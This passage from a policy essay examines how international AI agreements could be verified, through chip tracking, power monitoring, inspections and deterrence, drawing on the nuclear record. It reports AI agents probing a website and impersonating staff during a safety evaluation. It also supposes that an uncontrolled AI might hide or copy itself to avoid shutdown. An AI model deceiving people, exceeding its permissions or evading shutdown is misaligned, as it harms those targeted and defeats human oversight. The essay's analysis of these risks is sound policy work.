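A finished model is also much easier to hide than plutonium, because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could hardly prove to a rival that it had done so, so Barnett thinks governments would have to act before or during training.

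Detection also requires a rule that someone could break. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would forbid training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

### How large is a training run?

The size of a training run depends on its compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. To perform 10^27 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer's chips must together perform about 1.16×10^20 operations a second. If each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the developer needs about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 400 megawatts.

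These assumptions roughly fit the H100, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a reference point. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that each H100 draws about one kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server, and that cooling adds another 30 to 110 percent.

If training methods become ten times as efficient, a developer can train the same model with a tenth of the operations. The developer can also use fewer chips by running them for longer.

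| Operations | Length of run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100 days | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 740 days | 39,000 | 55 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 740 days | 3,900 | 5.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 100 days | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A training run can be too long to be worthwhile, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, but at about 740 days under an agreement that slowed progress. Such an agreement would therefore let a cheat train for longer on a smaller cluster, which is harder to find.

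### Chips, buildings, electricity and people

Chips are the most promising signal because so few companies can make them. TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could count new chips as they left a handful of factories.

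Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for three of the 100-day runs of 10^27 operations. But they may be scattered among many owners, and a missing record doesn't mean anyone is hiding them.

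Satellites can find large data centers, mostly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test in which a program for recognizing data centers found every site above that size in its sample and missed every site below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find.

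Outsiders can already study some large AI sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

Parshall is more hopeful about finding small sites, at least within one country. Sixteen H100s with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as twenty American households. Most businesses use much less power after closing, so a steady load stands out. The Canadian utility BC Hydro had a similar problem with cannabis growers who stole electricity. Parshall estimates that their sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the amounts recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

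A careful cheat would put the chips on the same electricity meter as a larger business, to hide their power use. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide sixteen chips this way. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such sites, and inspectors would have to find only one to expose it. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give them a 95 percent chance of finding one within two years. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 13 sites, so the same chance of detection would take roughly 24,000 inspections a year, compared with the 30,000 or so that American workplace safety inspectors make.

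These figures assume that inspectors who visit the right site always find the chips, and that the electricity data are genuine. A government checking its own companies could perhaps rely on the data, but a rival government could falsify them. Monitoring every business's power use would also be closer to mass surveillance than the methods known to have exposed the South Korean and Taiwanese programs.

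A secret AI project could also be detected through the people it needs. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. Hidden chip sites would also need willing hosts, electricians and internet providers. However, Parshall estimates that one or two full-time technicians could maintain 130 small sites, whereas the National Academies thought a completely secret nuclear weapons program would need at least several hundred people. If AI systems take over more of the research, projects will involve fewer people who could be watched or could inform on them.

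### From nuclear inspections to chip accounting

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments have checked nuclear agreements. Nuclear inspectors depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, though undetected violations would not appear in that record.

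Baker advised starting with a limited system and expanding it when governments became willing, as they had expanded safeguards from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker also thought engineers should first develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing commercial or military secrets.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked out what inspectors could do. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because developers can spread a training run over many buildings. To check that known chips were not doing forbidden training, inspectors could proceed as follows:

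1. Owners declare their chips, and inspectors visit to count them.
2. Cameras or security features in the chips show whether anyone moves them.
3. Owners keep a record of the work the chips do.
4. Inspectors repeat a sample of that work in a data center that both sides trust, and compare the results.
5. Inspectors add up the time they cannot account for and check whether it would be enough for a forbidden run.

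For example, a company with a million H100s has about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. The 100-day run of 10^27 operations would take about 700 million of them, or 8 percent. Inspectors who could account for 95 percent of the company's chip use could rule out such a run. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the run would take only 0.8 percent, and the 5 percent that inspectors couldn't account for would be enough for several such runs.

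Counting chips in person could begin immediately, but Scher and Thiergart say most other methods need years of development. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that a developer's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known clusters are doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden clusters exist. A cheat will probably exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, so excellent monitoring of known data centers is of limited use if nobody can find hidden ones.

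Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways, or layers, of doing these tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work | Someone might tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Suitable devices need development and testing |
| Sensors | Power use and other measurements test the declared record | Engineers have not solved some technical problems |
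| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations privately | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers could be ready soonest because they require no new technology. They also have nuclear precedents, including the informant who exposed Taiwan's secret plant. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

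An article in War on the Rocks is more skeptical. It argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse, because inspectors who see enough to be confident may also learn valuable secrets. Limiting what they see protects those secrets but leaves some doubt, which opponents at home can cite to demand more intrusive checks. Baker and colleagues hope to ease this problem with secure computers that would test a developer's models and data but report little more than whether they comply.

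### Checking where a chip is

Export controls are an early test of chip tracking because the United States already restricts where companies may send advanced chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could begin within about a year. Auditors could follow a random sample of chips through shipping papers from the factory to the final building, but smugglers can forge papers. Auditors could also visit the building and match serial numbers against the export records. Video inspections would cost less, but the owner could stage them or use AI to fake the video. The exporter could also ask a customer to return particular chips at short notice.

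Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough answer proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective and suggest using it first, followed by video or a visit if something looks wrong. It does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake its location.

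Inspectors who visit a site can be fooled too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged plan was to show inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Israel had fooled visiting American scientists at Dimona in much the same way. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone present and make sure the equipment runs.

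An inspectorate would also have trouble keeping its staff. Uppsala University (2026) points out that AI companies would probably pay inspectors more. It adds that AI capabilities change over periods of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their methods continually, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still work largely under rules from 1997.

### Why the signals are getting weaker

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take between about seven months and a little over two years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its compute limits or restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

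AI models are also quickly becoming cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of using a model with a given benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study which found that the cost of solving problems had fallen about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and threefold a year on another. These figures show how soon a capability that was once expensive becomes available to people with little money or equipment, though they do not show how many chips training requires because they cover only the cost of using a model.

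Many users do not need to train a model, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. A government or group that downloads an open-weight model gets its capabilities without producing any of the signals of a large training run.

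Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach forever, but they think verifiers could monitor the most advanced work so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. Open-weight models are only months behind, so governments may have little time to do this unless an agreement also slows development or restricts the release of weights.

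Developers can also divide a training run among many sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it separately for a while and then exchanges updates with the others. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) tries to make this difficult by requiring even small clusters to be registered. According to Parshall, a cluster could go unregistered only if it had less computing power than sixteen H100s and less than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. The memory limit forces a cheat to use a smaller model and train it for longer. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 operations would need about 34,000 sixteen-chip sites under this limit, compared with about 1,300 if the cheat could add memory freely.

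Finally, governments may have less time to respond as the world's stock of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need twelve months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because both countries would have kept adding chips. A detection system that took eight months to find cheating would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow after two years. These numbers are illustrative and the real times could be quite different, but the same problem would arise wherever chips kept accumulating during a pause.

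### How three incidents came to light

Counting chips or measuring electricity would probably not reveal misbehavior by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Outsiders may learn of the misbehavior only if the developer or the target reports it.

In three incidents in October 2026, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during a safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI published its own report on November 13 and said the agents had not accessed any private data.

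## Which designs for AI oversight does the nuclear record support?

Diplomats and informants found South Korea's weapons program, but stopping it also took officials who believed the evidence and had loans to withhold. Proposals for overseeing AI differ in how they would detect dangerous work and stop it. Some writers think dangerous technology may require watching nearly everyone, while others expect incentives and norms to restrain developers without surveillance. Others propose verifying a few inputs, such as chips, or letting rival governments watch and deter one another. Nuclear history most supports verifying a few inputs, provided someone is able and willing to act on the findings.

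### Watching nearly everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would want to destroy a city whatever the punishment.

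Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as at least 15 percent of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. One way to prevent it would be for everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for suspicious activity. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

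Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He argues that only mass surveillance, along with much stronger global governance, could protect against every technology of this kind. Narrower measures can protect against some of them. For example, laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of making it on their own machines.

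A real nuclear bomb needs fissile material, and outsiders could watch the few places that might supply it, so the nuclear record does not show that mass surveillance is necessary. It doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because Bostrom agrees that "we were lucky" in this respect.

Mass surveillance would also have failed to address the main problem in most nuclear cases, which was that the government itself wanted the bomb. If South Korea had monitored all its citizens in 1974, the reports would have gone to President Park. Bostrom recognizes that a government's perfect control of its own territory does nothing to restrain that government. More information would not have helped much with Pakistan in the 1980s either, since Washington already knew about the program.

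Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, so it is more like making fissile material than like wiring up glass and metal. Running a model that someone else has published is much easier. If a published model could help a small group kill millions of people, Bostrom's argument would apply, and the success of narrow detection in South Korea would provide little reassurance. Governments could avoid that situation only by acting before anyone released the weights.

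### Relying on incentives and norms

Most countries that could have built the bomb never tried, and Sweden decided against it through public debate. Demand-side scholars can therefore argue that capable actors often restrain themselves when a weapon seems useless, expensive or disreputable. This is good evidence about governments that have not started a weapons project, but much weaker evidence about those already working in secret, because no ruler running a serious project gave it up before outsiders had found at least part of it.

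AI development is already under way, and commercial pressure mostly encourages it, whereas such pressure helped restrain Argentina and Brazil from pursuing nuclear weapons. In Solingen's account, exporters and bankers opposed nuclear programs that put trade and loans at risk. A more capable AI model brings its developer customers and investment. Norms might still persuade companies to avoid particular uses or training methods.

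The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test of norms because it bans a whole class of weapons without a formal inspection system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four other security arrangements. The Soviet Union joined the convention, which took effect in 1975, but from 1973 to 1991 it ran Biopreparat, a secret program that employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned the program's scale only from defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and then Ken Alibek in 1992.

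Biopreparat suggests that a determined government can sign a treaty and ignore it when nobody checks. This one violation does not show that the ban failed everywhere, and other members may have complied because they found biological weapons repugnant. Biopreparat also shows that large programs do not always leak, since it stayed largely hidden for sixteen years with about fifty times as many employees as South Africa's bomb program.

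Incentives can still make an agreement easier to reach. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban helps its members with peaceful uses of chemistry. They suggest that an AI agreement could provide for sharing safe applications. Such benefits attract members and give them something to lose, but North Korea joined the NPT for the promise of reactors and then made a false declaration about its plutonium.

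### Verifying a few inputs

Targeted detection has the best nuclear record of the four approaches, and it worked between rivals that did not trust each other. Under START I, a treaty that reduced American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, inspectors from each country constantly monitored certain sites in the other. According to Wasil and colleagues, they could inspect every vehicle and container large enough to hold something the treaty limited. Inspectors could do similar work at the few factories that make advanced AI chips.

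The same history shows that verification is not enough. Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, but they had no power to punish it, and it still built a bomb. More recently, Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 but kept using the weapons, and the inspecting organization suspended Syria's rights in 2021. Russia protected Syria at the Security Council, so the findings led to little accountability.

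Inspections also last only as long as governments allow them. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, START I's successor, and the following February it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before. An AI agreement could likewise lose its inspectors over a dispute unrelated to AI.

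Inspectors also need tips. Wasil and colleagues credit an Iranian opposition group with the 2002 revelations that led the IAEA to investigate Iran. Inspectors who count chips would still need informants and employees who can tell them which building to enter.

### Leaving rivals to deter one another

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. They might steal information, launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb data centers. The threat of sabotage would give governments reason to hold back.

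Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, relies instead on the threat of retaliation. MAIM should therefore be tested against the history of attacks on nuclear programs, which had mixed results. Israel apparently ended Syria's project by bombing its reactor, but Iraq responded to a similar strike by pursuing enrichment in secret, and the 2025 strikes on Iran left the IAEA unable to account for the country's enriched uranium.

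A more serious problem is that the countries most likely to race for superintelligence are great powers, and no rival stopped a great power from getting the bomb. President Johnson judged an attack on China's program too risky even while it was small. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence more than they feared its first bomb, because it might let one country dominate all the others. They also think sabotage is easier now, since AI companies have lax security and their data centers are so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. A cyberattack might carry less risk of war than an air strike would have in 1964.

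That advantage may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project takes money and time away from research, and that a country that did so while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

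Rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A government might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a threat, and attack. American intelligence underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991 and overestimated them before the 2003 invasion.

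*Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, adds that the lines a government must not cross are unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one such line at AI systems that conduct AI research entirely without people. They argue that deterrence can work with some ambiguity, and that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. The last point is fair, but it does not make the threats more reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments under threat to accept location checks on chips and inspections of data centers, so their proposal would come to depend on much the same verification as the input-based approach.

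Pauly's assurance problem would remain. A government that stopped a project would have to believe that its rivals would leave its data centers alone. Those data centers would still be useful for ordinary work and could train a dangerous model later, so rivals would still have a reason to attack them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear cases involved governments, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. A company is easier to coerce than a country because it needs its home government's permission to operate, and courts can fine it or imprison its managers. But the home government may not want to use this power because it values the company's taxes, the military uses of its AI or its lead over foreign competitors, much as the United States valued Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union.

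Software is also harder to give up than a reactor. American officials could see that Taiwan's concrete-filled reprocessing plant was unusable, but they would be unable to confirm that a company had deleted every copy of a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other chokepoints.

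Governments may also have less time to respond. South Korea canceled the French plant eighteen months after the American embassy's first warning, which was fast enough because a bomb was still years away. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, but one of their critics thinks it could take days or weeks. At the short end of that range, even diplomacy as fast as its quickest nuclear success would be too slow, so officials would have to agree in advance on what evidence would justify action and who would take it.

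Neither the United States nor China has a patron that could restrain it as Washington restrained Seoul and Taipei. But many smaller countries need American-designed chips or foreign cloud services, and a supplier could threaten to withhold them. Washington used the loan for South Korea's reactor in a similar way. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. Withholding chips would work best on a country that had not yet bought the ones it needed.

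A small group has no alliance or foreign loans to lose, but its members can lose their money and freedom, which is enough to deter most people who expect to get caught. A cloud company can also close their account, which works even on people who don't fear punishment. Neither measure would reach an unidentified group running a published model on its own computers. Threats also would not deter the people Bostrom worries about most, even if detection were certain.

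Coercion would be still less dependable against an AI system acting outside human control. A threat works when the target values something others can take away and believes giving in will save it. Nobody knows whether an uncontrolled system would value anything in this way. If it did value continuing to run, a threat to shut it down might encourage it to hide or copy itself, and it would have little reason to believe a promise to leave it running. The useful leverage would be over the people and companies that supply its electricity, chips and accounts, who could cut it off without having to persuade it, as long as they found everywhere it was running.

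### Who could act under present rules?

The European Union and the United States already have some oversight of advanced models. The same questions apply to that oversight as to the nuclear cases.

| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects a problem? | Mainly developers, who must report to the European Commission | Developers that volunteer models for testing, or outsiders |
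| Who must believe it? | The Commission | The National Security Agency and other federal officials |
| Who has leverage? | The Commission, through fines and market access | The federal government, through export controls |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify the Commission about general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. It presumes such risks when training used more than 10^25 operations, an input that outsiders could in principle check. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

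Access to the European market could give the Commission leverage, as the loan for South Korea's reactor did for the United States, because companies want it and the Commission can withhold it. It would have little effect on a developer that does not sell in Europe, and less on a foreign government building a model for its own use. The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Its power to evaluate models partly addresses this, but evaluators who see only what the company shows them could be misled, as American scientists were at Dimona.

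American rules begin with the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a legal website, courts would quickly block a compulsory system that Congress had not authorized.

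On paper, the government can detect a dangerous model only if the developer offers it for testing, and there is no stated penalty for refusing. In practice, the government soon used export controls as leverage. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw the models for nearly three weeks. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only." The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of President Trump, but the two companies' behavior supports its point.

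The government acted much faster against Anthropic than it ever had against a foreign nuclear program, because it had legal power over a domestic company. But it had no agreed standard for acting. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards, with no formal test or threshold behind it. The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export law fits AI models poorly, partly because in May 2025 the administration rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

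CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalized its framework in August but has not released it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy may protect the details of security tests, but it creates an assurance problem because a company that doesn't know the rules cannot be confident that following them will keep its model on the market. It might then have less reason to volunteer bad news.

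Both systems concentrate on models that companies intend to release. South Korea's search for a plant corresponds to an earlier stage, before or during training, when a developer still needs chips and electricity. The EU's compute threshold could alert officials at that stage if developers reported honestly. The American order relies on developers to come forward and gives officials no new way to find undisclosed training runs.

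Amazon's report suggests one way to reduce this dependence on developers. Companies that host, test or buy AI models can notice and report problems that a developer has missed or concealed, just as supplier governments told Washington what South Korea was trying to buy. These companies may want to hurt a competitor or protect a customer, so officials would need the skill and access to check their reports.
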